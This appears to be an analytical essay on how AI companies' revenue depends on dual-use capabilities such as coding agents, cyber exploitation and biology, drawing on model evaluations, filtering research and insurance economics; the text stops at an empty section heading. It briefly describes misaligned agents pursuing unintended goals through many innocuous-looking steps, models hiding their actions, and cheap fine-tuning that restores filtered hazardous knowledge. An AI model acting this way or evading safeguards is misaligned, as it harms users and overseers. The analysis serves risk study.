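# Revenue from the same AI capabilities that create catastrophic risk

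## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large AI models and sell access to them. Much of what customers pay for is the models' ability to write software, work for hours without supervision, do AI research, find security flaws in computer systems, and answer expert questions in biology. The same abilities could help cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack on a power grid, or the loss of human control over AI systems. The claim is that this overlap puts profit and safety in direct conflict, because a company that restricts one of these abilities gives up sales.

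This claim is stronger than the complaint that companies spend too little on safety. Basic safety research costs a lot up front and rivals can use the results for free, so each company does less of it than would be best for the industry as a whole. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts this among the main distortions in the AI industry. A government grant could make up the shortfall, but it does much less when customers are paying for the capability that raises the risk, such as hacking. The company can then lower the risk only by selling less or selling a worse product.

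### Terms

A *tail risk* is a small chance of a very large harm, such as mass deaths or loss of control over AI systems. A *dual-use capability* is a skill that is useful both to legitimate customers and to people who mean harm. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief break in.

An *external cost* is harm from a product that falls on people other than its seller and buyer, such as smoke from a factory. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks*, business-school dean Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) applies the idea to the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Chakravorti objects that the company counts what AI could cost its shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. A prospectus exists to tell investors what they could lose, so the omission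 is not a sign of bad faith, but it does illustrate how a company's accounts can leave out external costs.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous skill at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic issued its first framework in 2023. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this first version matched levels of capability with required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not implement the protections in time. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on such frameworks. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026.

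The two companies' lists of dangerous capabilities overlap heavily. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks three areas and describes each as both useful and dangerous:

- Biological and chemical skill can lead to discoveries and cures, and can also make it easier to create and use weapons.
- Cybersecurity skill helps protect vulnerable systems, and also makes large-scale attacks possible.
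- AI self-improvement brings helpful capabilities sooner, and could make AI harder for people to control.

Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable" to be on the list. The last criterion matters for what follows because a court can do little about irreversible harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators in California and Europe, covers cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

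In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model reaches the lower level when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper level when it can dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Ordinary coding is not a separate category in OpenAI's lists, but it is hard to separate from the categories that are listed. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that its then unreleased model Astra had advanced significantly in both coding and cybersecurity, and said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" cyber threshold.

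### The decision rule

Suppose that restricting a capability costs a company *L* in profit each year. Selling it adds a probability *p* of a disaster in any given year. The disaster would do *H* of harm in total, of which *h* falls on the company itself. Then:

- the company gains by restricting the capability if *L* < *p* × *h*;
- society gains by restricting it if *L* < *p* × *H*.

In an invented example, a capability earns $5 billion in profit a year and adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. That is twice the profit, so society would do better without the capability. But the company is worth $1 trillion, and its owners can lose no more than that if it goes bankrupt, so their expected loss is at most 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. Giving up $5 billion a year to avoid that loss makes no commercial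 sense, so the company sells the capability.

With the same figures, society gains from a restriction once the yearly chance of disaster passes 0.05%, but the company gains only once it passes 0.5%. Between those two probabilities, a company that follows its own interest sells a product that does more expected harm than it earns. This range widens as the cost of the disaster grows relative to the company's value. It disappears if the disaster costs less than the company is worth and the company pays the full cost.

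The rule simplifies in two ways. It leaves out what customers lose when a capability goes away, which is whatever it was worth to them above the price they paid. If that came to more than $5 billion a year in the example, society too would be better off with the sale. The rule also takes *p* as known, and nobody knows it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that many AI risks have never materialized, so there are no past frequencies to draw on. They rely instead on a survey of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. The threshold for "catastrophic" was on the order of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below the disaster in the example. Because these judgments are about AI as a whole, they help little in setting *p* for one capability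 of one company.

The rule also describes a company that considers only money, but Anthropic is legally required to consider more. It is a public benefit corporation, and it states on the cover of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty allows the directors to refuse a profitable sale but doesn't specify how much profit they should give up. They may be willing to give up more than the prospectus suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company to investors, and so plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

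### Where the market does reward safety

Companies spend money on making models safer, and some of that spending pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) is a theoretical paper about when it does. The paper analyzes a single AI provider that sells one model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it sometimes gives a traveler bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation.

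In the model, a business that uses the chatbot has a cost per unit of output of

*a* + *b* / *N*^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, *b* sets the size of the penalty for imperfect safety training, *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and β determines how fast accidents fall as the data grows. With β at one half, four times as much data halves the accident cost. Both sides can add data. The provider's data helps every customer, though less per example, because it fits each customer's business less closely.

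The provider chooses its safety spending before it negotiates a fee with each business. The two sides then split whatever gain the chatbot brings. A safer chatbot has fewer accidents, so the gain is larger and the provider can charge more. The customers' losses alone therefore give the provider a reason to spend on safety, even in the basic version of the model, where it pays no damages and loses no reputation after an accident.

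Higher fees may not make the provider care enough about safety, because it keeps only part of the gain. Suppose the provider and its business customers split gains evenly, and some extra safety training would cost the provider $7 million and save the customers $10 million. The provider would collect only $5 million in higher fees, so it would skip the training, even though the training would leave the provider and its customers $3 million better off in total. The businesses would be willing to pay for the training as a group, but each negotiates alone. Competition leads the businesses to spend too much on their own safety, because each tries to outdo its rivals. Together they generally spend more than would maximize the industry's profit.

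Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. The paper covers only "lower-impact errors", which become less frequent along a smooth curve as safety data grows, in line with neural scaling laws. Nobody has observed how often catastrophes happen, so there is no such curve to fit for them. Other assumptions in the paper would also fail for a catastrophe. It assumes that paying customers bear the accident costs, but most victims of an epidemic would have no contract with anyone in the chain. It assumes that the penalty for skimping on safety is small relative to the market. It also assumes that extra safety spending never makes the AI model less useful, which rules out the trade-off at the center of the claim. The paper is good theoretical evidence that customers will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but it gives no comparable reason to expect them to pay for one that refuses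 to find security flaws.

### Damages and insurance

Legal liability is the usual way to make a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. Trout separates accidents that hurt a product's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers can punish an unsafe product by buying another one, which is roughly the mechanism in Tsoy's model. Third parties don't buy the product, so a company's incentive to avoid harming them has to come mostly from the threat of a lawsuit.

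That threat weakens as the harm grows. A company cannot pay more than it has, and lawyers call it "judgment-proof" when the damages would exceed its assets. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that such companies take less care. Trout doubts that companies as large as Microsoft or Alphabet would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim, but thinks smaller AI developers plausibly would be. No company could pay the $10 trillion in the invented example.

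One counterargument is that a bankrupt company also loses its future profits. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric have modeled how the wish to survive affects a company's caution. They found that a company may take more care than is efficient when lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest when the main threat is weak sales. AI developers racing for market share could easily be in the second situation. In the example, the company's $1 trillion value already includes the profits that investors expect, so counting lost future profits does not raise the $1 billion ceiling.

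Insurance can reward caution by making a company pay for a risk in advance, through premiums. Trout, who works for an AI risk insurer and favors a larger role for insurers, nevertheless estimates that commercial insurers could cover any one company for at most about $20 billion. At a 0.1% yearly risk, a fair premium for that much cover would be $20 million a year, which is trivial next to $5 billion of profit. The $10 trillion disaster would also cost about nine times the combined surplus capital of all US property and casualty insurers, which Trout gives as roughly $1.1 trillion. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and no insurer can cover human extinction.

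Anthropic makes a similar point to investors in its prospectus, warning that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic is held liable for smaller harms. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance did not fully pay, and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit. Even under those indemnities, Anthropic could pay no more than the company is worth.

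A disaster can hurt a company even if no court ever traces it to that company. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. Every developer therefore has some reason to fear accidents. But when a careless company causes one, its rivals share the damage to the industry's reputation and receive none of the profit from the sale.

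### What would weaken the claim

The conflict depends on facts that could be different. In the invented example, suppose the company could remove the dangerous skill without losing the useful one, and keep 90% of the revenue. The lost profit would fall from $5 billion to $500 million. That is less than the $1 billion the company itself stands to lose, so the company would restrict the skill without outside pressure.

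Cheap safeguards would have a similar effect. A filter that removed 90% of the added risk would save the company $900 million a year in expected losses. If the filter cost $600 million, including computing power and lost customers, the company would install it out of self-interest. The company would not install a $2 billion filter, even though it would spare society $9 billion of expected harm.

Stronger liability could also close the gap, but damages after a disaster cannot raise the company's expected loss above $1 billion, so the charge would have to come earlier. Trout has proposed that governments act as insurer of last resort for disasters too large for the market and collect premiums that reflect the risk, which would amount to a tax on dangerous products. A premium of $10 billion a year would stop the sale in the example, but the correct premium is hard to set. Trout notes that the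 US government has struggled to price flood insurance and charges essentially flat rates for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and those risks have some history. An official who put the chance of an AI disaster at 0.04% instead of 0.1% would charge $4 billion, and the company would pay it and keep selling.

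## Why useful and dangerous skills overlap in one model

Whether a company can remove a dangerous skill from a model and still keep its customers depends on how the model acquired the skill. Sometimes the useful and harmful acts are identical, and only the user's purpose differs. Sometimes a dangerous skill appears because the model has improved at everything, though nobody trained it for that skill. Other dangerous skills depend on specialist knowledge, which a company can leave out of training with little effect on the model's other abilities.

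### The same act with a different purpose

A model uses the same skill to find a software flaw whether a bank or a thief asks, so the AI company has to guess the user's purpose from the circumstances.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and test report for a model released that July, describes one such guess about who is asking. Anyone may use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship it. A program's owner has the source code and an outsider often doesn't, so the type of file is a clue to which of them is asking. The clue is imperfect because some people have innocent reasons to search binaries, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attacker can download the source code of any open-source program.

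Useful and dangerous skills also overlap in biology. Two of Anthropic's tests for dangerous biological skill come from Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model predicts which altered versions of a virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Gene therapies use this harmless virus to carry DNA, so the skill has obvious medical value, but Anthropic also treats it as an early sign that a model could help design more dangerous viruses. In the other test, the model designs RNA sequences, and Dyno grades the results by the rubric it has used on 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field, which in effect makes it a hiring test as well.

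### Dangerous skills that come with general ability

Anthropic announced the model Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released it only to selected partners because of its hacking skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of that skill, describes an experiment using flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox web browser. The models had to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of the software. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

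According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They call the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and say the same improvements also made the model much better at fixing flaws.

A model looking for a security flaw reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, adds debugging tools if it needs them, and tries again. A programmer tracking down an ordinary bug does much the same, so training that makes a model better at debugging will probably make it better at hacking too.

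A model that wasn't explicitly trained to hack may still have learned how from its training data. Text from the public internet includes plenty of writing about security, and outsiders cannot inspect what Anthropic trained on. Models in which the company tried to reduce the skill provide better evidence. Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cyber skills while training Opus 4.7. That model was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show whether the experiments worked.

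*Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic intentionally avoided training the next two Opus models, 4.8 and 5, on cyber tasks. Opus 5 improved at them anyway. In a later version of the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a complete exploit in 8.8% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Anthropic attributes this skill to general ability, and gives the same explanation for Sonnet 5, which is less capable at hacking than either Opus model. Leaving out cyber training may have slowed the growth of the skill, but it did not stop it.

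### Knowledge that a company can leave out

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. The two main ways to limit dangerous knowledge are *data filtering*, which removes the relevant text before pretraining, and *unlearning*, which trains the finished model further to suppress the knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. One model saw all the data. For another, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", which cut about 8% of the documents. For a milder version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a small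 classifier and put back the ones it labeled harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

The researchers tested for knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless public questions. They had to clean up the test first, because a model could get 46% on the original multiple-choice questions by always picking the longest answer. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filter also helped on multiple-choice questions, though less than *circuit breaking*, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Scores on general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology did not drop noticeably.

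The methods differed most in how well they withstood fine-tuning, which is further training that an attacker can do on any model whose parameters are public. Earlier unlearning safeguards failed within several hundred steps, while the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not change the filtered models' lack of biothreat knowledge.

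*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack of ten thousand steps would cost about $50. That assumes the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their best models private, so outsiders cannot retrain them at will. A bigger weakness for these companies is that users can supply the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they were given the relevant abstract before answering. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

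The researchers also point out that this weakness could be useful to a company that controls access. It could sell everyone a model without the dangerous knowledge and give trusted customers a database that contains it. The company would keep some of the sales that permanent deletion would lose.

The researchers found no noticeable loss, but they tested harmless biology with school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, which overlapped too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. The result therefore shows that filtering spares other subjects. A vaccine developer would get a worse product, because the deleted knowledge is exactly what they would pay for.

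### Larger models and narrower filters

Two studies from 2026 tested whether filtering still works as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so an article with one medical sentence could stay in the training data without that sentence.

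After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Dropping whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the models that companies sell are far larger than the largest one tested, which had 1.8 billion parameters.

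Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones from the smallest size to the largest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

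That average combines very different results for different viruses. For the largest model, nearly all of the clear damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions about the family that includes influenza barely changed. Fine-tuning on the deleted sequences restored the lost skill for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

Filtering also seems to need to remove a broad subject to work well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not a niche topic or a tendency such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that filters for very large datasets are costly, make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data. This is awkward for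 a company trying to protect its revenue, because broader filtering works better but takes useful knowledge away from more customers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is still an open question whether filtering training data can separate attack from defense in computer security. Evidence from Mythos Preview and Opus 5 gives reason to doubt that it can. If a model learns to hack by becoming a better programmer, filtering out what taught it to hack would also remove much of what taught it to program.

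### How closely danger follows general ability

If dangerous skills come from general ability, then models that score higher on general tests should also score higher on tests of dangerous skills. Anthropic's tests of three of its models allow a rough check. Opus 4.8 is the oldest and weakest, and Opus 5 replaced it. Mythos 5 belongs to Anthropic's most capable tier and is available only to vetted customers. The same underlying model is sold to the public, with more safeguards, under the name Fable 5. Anthropic ran the cyber tests with safeguards switched off.

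| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images (experts average 0.22) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Firefox attempts that ended in a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 does substantially better than Opus 4.8 across Anthropic's general tests, and it scores higher on every line of the table. So far this fits the idea that danger rises with general ability.

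Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are a harder case because they are about equally capable in general. On Anthropic's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, well within the margin of error. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a similar result from an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, which gave 61 points to Opus 5 and 60 to Fable 5, although Fable 5's safeguards were on and may have lowered its score. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are also about equally good at answering virology questions and finding software flaws. But Mythos 5 is much better at turning flaws into exploits, and clearly better at long attacks. A general score evidently predicts some dangerous skills much better than others.

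Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training may have held back its ability to write exploits, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap with Mythos 5. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack either, and it rates Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. The gap also depends on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks on computer networks. The model completed one of the attacks in 8 of 10 attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

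Three models from one company are too few for a meaningful correlation. But they show that two models with the same general score can differ in how dangerous they are, and that the difference may be hard to find with short tests.

### What Opus 5 shows about biology

Opus 5 at first seems to show that a company can separate useful skills from dangerous ones. Anthropic judged it less dangerous than Mythos 5 in biology and gave it lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5, even though its general ability was about the same. Anthropic now sends biology requests that Fable 5 blocks to Opus 5, reasoning that Opus 5 can give a malicious user less help.

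Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better, so a lack of biological knowledge was not the reason for that judgment. The models differed in a small experiment that gave each one 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project on its own. The task was to design 30 proteins that attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. One run dropped part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered no designs and produced no output for the last 8 hours. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 repeatedly got stuck in loops of checking its own work.

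So the safer model was safer because it was worse at finishing long projects. A drug company would have lost its money on the same project. Anthropic's customers would presumably like this weakness fixed, but fixing it would also remove the main reason to think the model is less dangerous.

The evidence is also limited. The experiment had three runs in total, and Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model) or trials with human participants for Opus 5, because it did not think the model went beyond Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Opus 5 scored marginally higher than Mythos 5 on virology and questions why the two should have different biology limits. Mowshowitz attributes the scores to virology tests that seem to consist of separate steps, which don't draw on a larger model's other strengths. That would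 fit a gap between the models that appears only in long projects.

The lighter limits lasted for one generation. Anthropic's product page for the successor, *Claude Opus 5.5*, describes it as the first Opus model to launch with safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity similar to those of Fable 5.1, the updated Fable. By then, the cheaper Opus model performed at about the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

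Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on the public version. In this top tier, Anthropic keeps the dangerous skills in the model and controls who can use them, rather than trying to make a separate, safer model.

### Which capabilities a company can separate

On this evidence, autonomy is the hardest of the five capabilities to separate from its dangers, and biology is the easiest.

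Customers pay for autonomy because they want a model that can work for hours on something important without supervision. Anthropic's worry about misaligned AI starts from the same ability, combined with access to sensitive systems and some skill at hiding its actions. A company can try to train a model to behave well when nobody is watching, but removing its ability to work alone would make it less valuable. Autonomy also makes other skills more dangerous, as the protein project suggests.

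Useful and dangerous skills are nearly as hard to separate in AI research. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of another model. On the hard version, Opus 5 achieved a speedup of about 14 times, compared with 8 times for Mythos 5. AI companies want models with this ability, which safety researchers fear. A company can limit outsiders' access to the skill, and Anthropic redirects some requests about developing advanced language models from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5. But its own staff use its models for research every day, and blocking customers doesn't limit progress inside the company.

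Ordinary coding skill causes little catastrophic harm directly, but it contributes to hacking and AI research. No AI company would remove it, because coding is so much of what they sell. The practical question is whether a company can sell a model that is strong at coding but weaker at hacking.

Useful and dangerous cyber skills can be partly separated. Finding a flaw is so close to fixing it that Opus 5, with no cyber training, matched Mythos 5 at finding them. Writing exploits is less like everyday programming, and Opus 5 was much worse at it than Mythos 5, even while Anthropic was advertising Opus 5 as the best available model on some coding tests. That gap helps a company that wants to limit dangerous skills and keep its coding customers. But Opus 5 still produced a complete exploit in more than half of its attempts on Firefox.

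Biology is the only one of the five in which experiments have removed much of the relevant knowledge from a model while leaving its knowledge of other subjects intact. A company that filtered virology out of its training data would lose some vaccine developers as customers but would probably keep its software customers, so the lost profit could be small. Its model could still answer dangerous questions for anyone who supplied the right papers.

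## Coding agents that work for hours without supervision

A coding agent is a model that can read a customer's code, plan a change, write it, test it and fix whatever fails. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex. A programmer can approve every step, or assign a task in the evening and look at the result in the morning. Customers pay for unsupervised work because it saves the most labor, but it is also riskier because nobody is watching what the agent does.

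### Coding's share of revenue

Neither company publishes a current revenue figure for coding. Amplifying's product profile *Claude Code* notes that Anthropic's prospectus does not update Claude Code's revenue, so the best estimate dates from early 2026. Anthropic's annual run rate (recent sales projected over a full year) was then $14 billion, and Claude Code's revenue had doubled since January 1, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) puts Claude Code at $2.5 billion a year, which would be about 18% of the total. In January, WIRED had reported a share of roughly 12%, according to the software firm IndiaNIC.

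Coding as a whole probably brought in more than 18%, because a business that builds its own coding tool on Claude pays Anthropic for access to the model rather than for Claude Code. But some Claude Code customers use it for short edits and check each one. Neither company reports how much it earns from long unsupervised runs.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, the top 5% of Claude Code users on its Enterprise plan spent about 20 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as the average Enterprise user who did not use Claude Code. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that those other users average less than $75 a month, so the heavy users spend up to about $1,500 a month each.

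OpenAI's figures are even less specific. Business customers supplied more than half of its roughly $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, which Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes to coding agents, a new model and a workplace version of ChatGPT. Half of revenue is therefore a loose upper limit on what businesses pay OpenAI for coding. *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president said its enterprise business doubled in the quarter. If the comparison is with the previous quarter, business customers accounted for about three-quarters of the company's growth.

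Demand for agents is also spreading beyond programmers. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, released in January 2026, reads files, moves between applications and carries out office tasks. Anthropic says customers adopted it faster than Claude Code at the same stage. Inside OpenAI, 98% of employees use Codex agents, and use by people who aren't developers has grown 137-fold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*). OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to paying customers because they work for the company that makes the product.

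### How a long run earns more than an answer

AI companies charge many business customers by the token. Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, the tokens the model writes. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, therefore earns Anthropic $0.05, while an agent that writes 5 million tokens in one run earns it $250. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, that run would take about 14 hours. Much of the text would be reasoning, commands and failed attempts that the customer never reads. These figures leave out the text the model takes in, which the customer also pays for.

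The $250 is revenue, not profit, because Anthropic has to pay for the computing. The customer compares that price with the cost of labor. If the agent does a job that would take a programmer eight hours at $100 an hour, the customer saves $550.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how much time a better model saves. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. At $100 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved would be worth $360, before subtracting the cost of tokens. This was a small pilot on a single task, and no group worked without AI. Participants also stayed involved throughout, so it doesn't measure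 the larger saving a customer might get by leaving the agent alone.

Falling costs give AI companies another reason to sell longer runs. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Customers' spending would therefore fall unless they assigned about two-thirds more work of the same kind or moved on to bigger jobs.

### How long the tasks can be

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization calculates it:

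1. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and usually takes an average of the successful times as the length of each task.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the point at which that chance is 50%.

A model with a 10-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people 10 hours, but its chance of success varies from task to task. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A customer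 can learn which kinds of task an agent handles well and assign it those.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best time horizon was about 50 minutes and doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) instead reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, now doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its older set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

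The speed of improvement is more certain than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would put the true figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

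In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Some early progress in time horizons was therefore easier than it looked, though this objection does not apply to progress from one hour to 27 hours.

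The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble paid work. METR's main tasks come with complete instructions, and a computer can check the answers. Models did worse when METR tested their judgment. The models designed new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

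*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that, for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so part of the gap may come from the method, but it would take a very large error to explain all of it.

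An agent that fails half the time can still be worth buying. Suppose a customer assigns it ten tasks that would each take a person 27 hours, and each run costs $250. The customer pays $2,500 and gets five completed tasks, which would have cost $13,500 in labor at $100 an hour. This works only if the customer can tell which runs succeeded without much work, which is easiest when the software has good automatic tests.

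### How unsupervised work adds risk

A person who checks an agent's work can limit the consequences of its mistakes, but can't prevent the mistakes themselves. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in every 10,000 actions. Over a run of 2,000 actions, the chance of at least one is about 18%. If someone checks after every 20 actions, the agent can take at most 19 more after a harmful one before the person has a chance to notice. If nobody checks until the end, it takes about 1,000 more on average, and some of those will build on the mistake.

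Agents also need access to real systems. A chatbot's bad advice does no harm until a person acts on it, but Claude Code runs commands and changes files itself, and Cowork operates a company's applications directly. Some of this work has serious consequences. For example, NASA engineers have used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars. An agent with no passwords and no internet connection would be safer, but it could not do much of what customers want.

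A coding agent may have a misaligned aim, meaning a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended. This can be worse than random mistakes, which tend not to advance any single goal and many of which crash the program. An agent with a misaligned aim can take hundreds of steps toward the same goal, and each step may look harmless by itself. Longer tasks give it more time to do so, and the skill at planning and recovering from setbacks that customers pay for also helps it succeed.

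Companies also run many copies of the same model at once. A flaw in a popular model may therefore appear in every customer's agents on the same day, whereas one programmer's bad habit affects one team.

### The incidents of summer 2026

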